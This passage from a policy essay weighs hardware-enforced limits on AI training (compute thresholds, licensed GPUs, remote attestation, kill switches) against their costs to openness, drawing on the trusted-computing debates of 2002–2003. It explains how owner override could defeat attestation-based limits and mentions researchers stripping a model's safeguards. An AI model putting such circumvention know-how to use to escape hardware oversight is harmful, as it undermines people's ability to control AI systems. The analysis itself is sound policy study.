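| Training above this needs monitoring | 10^22 | 3.2 years |
| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10^23 | 32 years |
| Ban on training a new model | 10^24 | 317 years |

The 80-minute fine-tuning job uses about 1/200,000 of the computation at which the ban on further training begins. MIRI's draft would also require anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to keep them in a monitored facility. An owner would need between 50 and 100 RTX 4090s to match that, depending on how you measure speed. A private owner with a few graphics cards could therefore keep them and go on fine-tuning.

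MIRI's draft would have more effect on owners who pool their machines, because it counts chips that work together over a network as one group. Pluralis Research's 2026 run used 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in 40 days, an average of about 9 × 10^15 per second. Sixteen H100s can do at most about 1.6 × 10^16 per second, and training rarely uses much more than half of a chip's maximum, so the volunteers' machines were probably over the limit. The draft would have required Pluralis to move them all into a monitored building, which would defeat the purpose of using volunteers' computers.

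## What enforcement costs in openness

A training limit built into every graphics card would burden all owners, including the great majority who never train a model. Programmers, campaigners and computer companies argued about very similar burdens in 2002 and 2003, when the industry first planned to put security chips in ordinary PCs.

### The trusted-computing dispute

The industry called its plan trusted computing. Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP, AMD and others agreed on a standard for the chip now known as the TPM, while Microsoft worked on a related system called Palladium. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, describes four functions of the new hardware. It would stop programs from reading one another's memory, keep spyware from recording what the user typed and saw, lock stored files to one program on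 one computer, and let the computer prove to others what software it was running. This last function, called remote attestation, caused most of the problems.

Anderson (2003), a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* that trusted computing would pass ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. Owners could turn the features off, but their PCs would then no longer get the keys to protected files or bank accounts, which Anderson thought might become intolerable by 2008. Anderson also expected courts and governments to find uses for the system. Police might start by having every PC delete an illegal picture, and a dictatorship could eventually delete everything a dissident had ever written.

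Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the plan "treacherous computing". In his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he warned that some PCs might block free operating systems from starting, and that telling others how to get around this could be a crime.

Safford (2002), in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, defended the chip against an earlier version of Anderson's list. Safford worked at IBM Research but was giving a personal view. Safford pointed out that the chip runs no programs and can't block any, and that owners can switch it off. Its designers wanted to protect owners' keys from malicious software. They did not try to make it withstand physical tampering by the owner, which film studios would have needed. Anderson had also described a process for certifying software, which Safford called pure invention.

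Safford was right about the chip, since a PC with a TPM still runs whatever its owner installs. Anderson's revised list of August 2003 also describes the chip as passive, and in 2015 Stallman added a note that TPMs had failed as a tool for DRM and were not dangerous. But Anderson and Stallman correctly predicted what companies would eventually do with attestation. In 2022 Stallman added another note, because newer TPMs could support DRM and Google's checks already kept some bank apps from running on GrapheneOS.

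Other defenders replied that attestation is voluntary. Unlimited Freedom's blog post *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003) argued that owners can always decline a service that requires it. That is true, but declining can have serious consequences if the service is a bank.

The TPM is fairly harmless to owners because it blocks nothing and they can switch it off. Safford's defence of it wouldn't work for a training limit, which is useful only if it blocks some training and owners can't switch it off.

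### Owner override

Schoen wanted to keep the protection against viruses without giving companies power over owners. *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (Boing Boing, 2002) sketched an early version of the idea after trusted-computing developers asked their critics how to redesign the system. With "owner override", an owner physically at the computer could make it attest to any software the owner chose, even if the computer was running something else.

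In the earlier game server example, a PC with an approved kernel had the value 5c1e in its TPM, and a PC with an altered kernel had a907. With owner override, the owner of the altered PC could tell the TPM to sign 5c1e anyway, and the server would let the player in. A virus couldn't do this, because the override requires proof of physical presence. An attestation would therefore still reveal changes that the owner didn't know about.

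Schoen acknowledged that the override would rule out some useful things. Game companies couldn't use attestation to stop cheating, and nobody could send data to an untrusted person's computer and control what happened to it there. A company could still check its employees' laptops, because only the company, as their owner, could use the override.

Freedom to Tinker's *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003) judged that letting owners override attestation would remove most of the harm and keep most of the security. Unlimited Freedom replied that this would make attestation useless, like letting anyone forge a certificate. That overstates the problem, since a bank could still learn that a virus had altered a customer's PC. Stanford CIS (2003) considered a legal rule against misusing attestation instead, but noted that companies could easily disguise an anti-competitive motive as a security reason.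 According to Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, the industry group's members resisted owner override.

Owner override would defeat a training limit that relied on attestation. A developer who tried to send decryption keys only to approved software would in practice be sending them to anyone willing to use the override.

### A computer that runs every program except one

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hacker conference, the writer and campaigner Doctorow (2011) argued more broadly that engineers can't build a computer that runs every program except those that somebody wants to forbid. He compared computers to wheels. A law can ban hands-free phones from cars without changing what a car is, but nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. The closest engineers can get is an ordinary computer with extra software that watches the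 owner and overrules them. For example, Sony put hidden software on 6 million music CDs to stop people from copying them, and the software made buyers' computers misreport which programs were running.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, supports part of this argument by showing that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a given behaviour. But a limiter can still work if it is right most of the time, or if it refuses everything that isn't on an approved list, as an iPhone does.

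Doctorow also predicted that banning particular programs would be "wholly ineffective", which was too strong. The Xbox One is a general-purpose computer with a lock that held for more than 12 years. A compute meter doesn't examine the owner's programs, so it restricts games as much as training. To restrict only training, a device has to monitor what its owner does, so Doctorow's point about surveillance still applies to any selective limit.

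### Research, privacy and repair

Research on open models would be among the first things to suffer, because researchers often have to do what a limit would forbid. Qi and colleagues, for example, removed a model's safeguards to find out how easily it could be done. A regulator could issue permits for such experiments, but it would then decide who could look for faults in the models. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told a US Senate committee on 3 December that open models can help researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety. Huang runs Nvidia, which profits when people run models on their own hardware, but researchers do need access to the weights for much of this work.

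People in poorer countries could lose even more. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 study that found only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and only 30 hosted regions with GPUs. Elsewhere, downloading a small model and adapting it on local hardware may be the only practical way to get one that suits the local language or institutions.

How much privacy the owner loses depends on what the device reports. Rohlf (2024) describes licensed chips that would report their usage to the licence issuer. Even a bare count of operations can hint at how a chip is used. A graphics card that uses up a licence for 10^20 FLOP in 12 days has probably run day and night, while one that takes three months may belong to someone who plays games in the evening. The licence also has to identify the chip, and usually its buyer. Safford noted in 2002 that the TPM's permanent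 key uniquely identifies a computer. At the time, IBM had never recorded these keys because no customer had asked it to, but a licensing authority would have to record them.

FlexHEG's signed receipts would reveal less. They would work for enforcing a cap on computation, but they wouldn't identify harmful fine-tuning. A program has to read a user's private letters or medical notes to recognise ten harmful examples among them.

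Limits could also make hardware harder to repair. Anderson gave examples of companies that used locks to control spare parts and repairs. Printer makers had put authentication chips in ink cartridges since 1996, some phone makers did the same with batteries, and car makers used secret data formats to keep work from independent garages. A FlexHEG card might be even harder to repair, because a shop that opened its sealed enclosure to replace a faulty memory chip could permanently disable the card.

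A licence tied to one card would complicate resale too, because the buyer would need a new licence and might not get one if the seller had broken the rules. Owners could also lose their work when a card failed. Unlimited Freedom, which otherwise favoured trusted computing, warned in 2003 that people might be unable to recover data locked to a broken computer. The same could happen to a fine-tuned model encrypted for one graphics card, unless its developer was still in business and willing to issue another key.

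### Small developers and blocked work

The fixed cost of approval is hardest on developers with few users. If certifying a training program cost $50,000, a company with a million users would pay 5 cents per user, while a specialist with 500 would pay $100 per user. Anderson predicted that certification would keep out volunteer programmers, who have no sales to pay for it. They could still change free software, but the altered version would lack the certificate it needed to work with protected files and services.

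Geyko and colleagues repaired a fault in Apple's training software that Apple hadn't repaired. If the iPhone had accepted only approved training code, they would have needed permission to test their repair.

Most of a detector's alarms on home computers would be false, so a limiter that relied on it would block harmless work, and would block more as the number of cards grew. Suppose that 10 million cards each run one demanding job a day, and that the limiter wrongly stops one harmless job in 1,000. It would then stop about 10,000 harmless jobs a day. If each mistake wasted an hour, owners would lose 3.65 million hours a year, worth $73 million at $20 an hour. These figures are invented, and the assumed error rate is lower than most published detectors achieve.

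Some owners would avoid the limit. Gomes warns that rules with too many false alarms and compliance costs push people towards unsupervised hardware.

### Power over the keys

Whoever signs the licences and firmware could use the same power for other purposes. For example, a system that can block fine-tuning on instructions for a weapon can also block it on a banned newspaper. Anderson compared trusted computing to making everyone use the same bank, accountant or lawyer.

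Gomes argues for hardware controls but takes this danger seriously, citing a 2024 warning by the researcher Vipra that governments could use the controls to shut down legitimate businesses in favour of competitors. Gomes would require several parties to sign every order to slow or disable a chip, much as the use of some nuclear weapons requires approval from more than one official. Officials would record each order in a public log, and civil society groups could inspect the log and challenge decisions. The rules would expire unless legislators renewed them.

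These safeguards would make it harder for one government or employee to abuse the system. They would protect less against a group of governments that wanted the same thing, such as suppressing software that hides people's communications from the police. They would also let outsiders object, but only after somebody had built the means of control.

### The kill-switch dispute

A chip that someone can turn off remotely is a security risk even if its maker and government have good intentions. This risk became a commercial problem for Nvidia on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with American export rules. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the regulator cited unnamed American experts, who had reportedly said that Nvidia could already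 track its chips and disable them remotely. The regulator also mentioned a proposal by American lawmakers to require tracking. The United States had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier.

Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such feature, and on 5 August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a broader argument against adding one. Nvidia points out that its GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so an attacker who gained control of a kill switch could do enormous damage. It also cites the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the government's access made people distrust it.

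The argument is strongest against a secret command that works on every chip. An expiring licence is somewhat safer because there is no "off" command to steal, and a thief with the signing key could unlock chips but not shut them down. An attacker could still stop the licensing servers from issuing renewals. If 10 million cards had 30-day licences and each tried to renew on the last day, a three-day failure would stop about a million of them. Cards that tried to renew ten days early would keep working through the same failure. Longer licences also give more protection against accidents, but they let an owner who has lost permission keep using the cards for longer.

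These precautions don't help if the authority itself decides to withhold the licences. Anderson imagined in 2003 that a future American president might have two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to turn off its PCs. An audience member in Berlin asked about the button for Europe. In a 2024 paper that Gomes cites, Heim warned that a remote off-switch could deter even America's allies from buying the chips. China's reaction to the H20 suggests that even the possibility of such a switch can threaten sales.

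Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this view, but it accepts monitoring software that customers know about and agree to. Huang told the Senate committee that Nvidia had deployed one such system, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. A data-centre customer that refuses Nvidia's conditions may have trouble getting chips, so its consent isn't always freely given. Still, software that detects missing chips is much less dangerous for hospitals and airports than software that can turn chips off.

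### Why some of the cost may be worth paying

The case for a limit begins with the harm altered models could do. Gomes lists cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons among the main threats. Doctorow admitted that some future programs would alarm even a strong opponent of locks.

The $73 million of lost time in the earlier example would be worth paying if it prevented a large enough disaster. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, the limit would have to reduce its yearly probability by 0.73 percentage points to cover that one cost:

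$73 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.0073

This is a modest requirement for a limit that works. But if the likely attackers could rent a GPU or use an old one, the reduction might be close to zero, and owners would have paid for little or no benefit. The calculation also leaves out harm to research, privacy and political freedom, which is harder to put in dollars.

Enforceable limits might also let developers release more. Unlimited Freedom made an early version of this argument, saying that critics should not assume companies would offer the same services without attestation, because some services might not exist if companies couldn't protect their data. A developer who thought a model too dangerous to publish might likewise let people run an encrypted copy at home, which would keep users' questions off the developer's servers.

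In May 2024, OpenAI's post *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* proposed extending trusted computing to AI accelerators, which would provide some of the technology needed for enforcement. Each GPU could prove its identity, and developers could encrypt weights so that only GPUs belonging to authorised parties could read them. Some people who run models on their own computers saw this as a step towards GPUs that would run only approved models. OpenAI hadn't asked for that and was mainly concerned with the theft of weights from data centres. But the critics had a point, because a licensing scheme would also need GPUs that can prove their identity.

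Encrypted weights would be an improvement on access through a website, but they aren't open in the usual sense. A researcher couldn't examine them directly, and the developer could later stop issuing keys. Encryption would also lead to more releases only if developers trusted TEEs to protect the weights, and the attacks of autumn 2025 gave them good reason not to trust current ones in a stranger's home.

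*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Gomes, makes the fullest argument that hardware controls could support openness. Gomes argues that restricting access to open models may make AI less safe, because people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored tools. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a 2025 survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their employees used forbidden AI tools. These are examples of people evading restrictions, but they don't measure what happens when a developer stops publishing weights.

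Gomes would instead allow wide distribution and start with three rules for the hardware:

- Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a certain amount of computation.
- The most capable models would run only in approved installations, with protection against unauthorised copying.
- Chips would check in periodically, and would lose some of their abilities if they missed the deadline.

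The first rule would miss the problem that Gomes considers most serious. Gomes criticises existing laws because removing a model's safeguards takes too little computation to reach their thresholds, but the record of training runs in Gomes' plan has a threshold too. The second rule would effectively end open weights for the most capable models, because people couldn't freely copy them. The plan could help a regulator supervise large companies, but it doesn't show how to keep models fully open while preventing harmful fine-tuning at home.

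### Less restrictive designs

Designers could reduce these costs in several ways, but most of them work by giving owners a way out of the limit.

| Design | What owners gain | What enforcement gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exempting small machines | Freedom from limits and monitoring at home | Control of home fine-tuning, including the removal of safeguards |
| Open-source root of trust | Experts can look for hidden functions | Very little, unless the lock depends on a secret design |
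| Owner-held keys | They can install any system they trust | Any limit that the owner chooses to remove |
| Voluntary attestation | They can refuse to report and still use the device | Control of anyone who trains offline |
| Developer mode | They can run their own programs without breaking the lock | Control of training on any readable weights |

Exempting small machines does the most to reduce the burden of enforcement for most people. If the exemption covered any computer that sustains up to 10^15 FLOP per second, a person could own ten good graphics cards without a licence. Those cards would take about 317 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator could still control the largest training runs, as long as it counted pooled machines as one.

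The maker of an open-source root of trust publishes the design and code that every later check relies on. OpenTitan, a project that Google and several partners announced in 2019, does this for a security chip. Schoen warned that buyers can't easily confirm that a chip matches its published design. Gomes would require only the interfaces to be open and let companies keep the rest of the design secret, which would make hidden functions harder to find. Publishing the code also doesn't let owners change it, because the maker can keep the signing key.

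Owner-held keys let owners decide which software can start. In Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012), Doctorow contrasted two uses of a TPM. With "lockdown", the maker decides whose software can start. With "certainty", the owner decides, and the chip warns if anything else tries to start. Unlike owner override, this doesn't require the computer to misreport what it is running, so a bank or game company could still refuse a system that the owner had signed. But the owner could also sign a system with no training limit and use it offline.

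Voluntary attestation could work for companies that want something in return, such as early access to a powerful model, but it might not stay voluntary for everyone else. In *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, Schoen (2003) warned Intel that such technology could reduce owners' choice and privacy even if it were opt-in. A government could reduce the pressure to attest by forbidding banks and other essential services from demanding attestations about training, but it would lose one of its few ways to influence people with a single device.

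A graphics card could have separate modes, like the Xbox, which runs its owner's programs in one mode and shop-bought games in another. In developer mode, the card could run any program but not decrypt protected models. This would keep encrypted weights from the card's owner, at least until someone broke the protection, but it wouldn't limit training that didn't use those weights.
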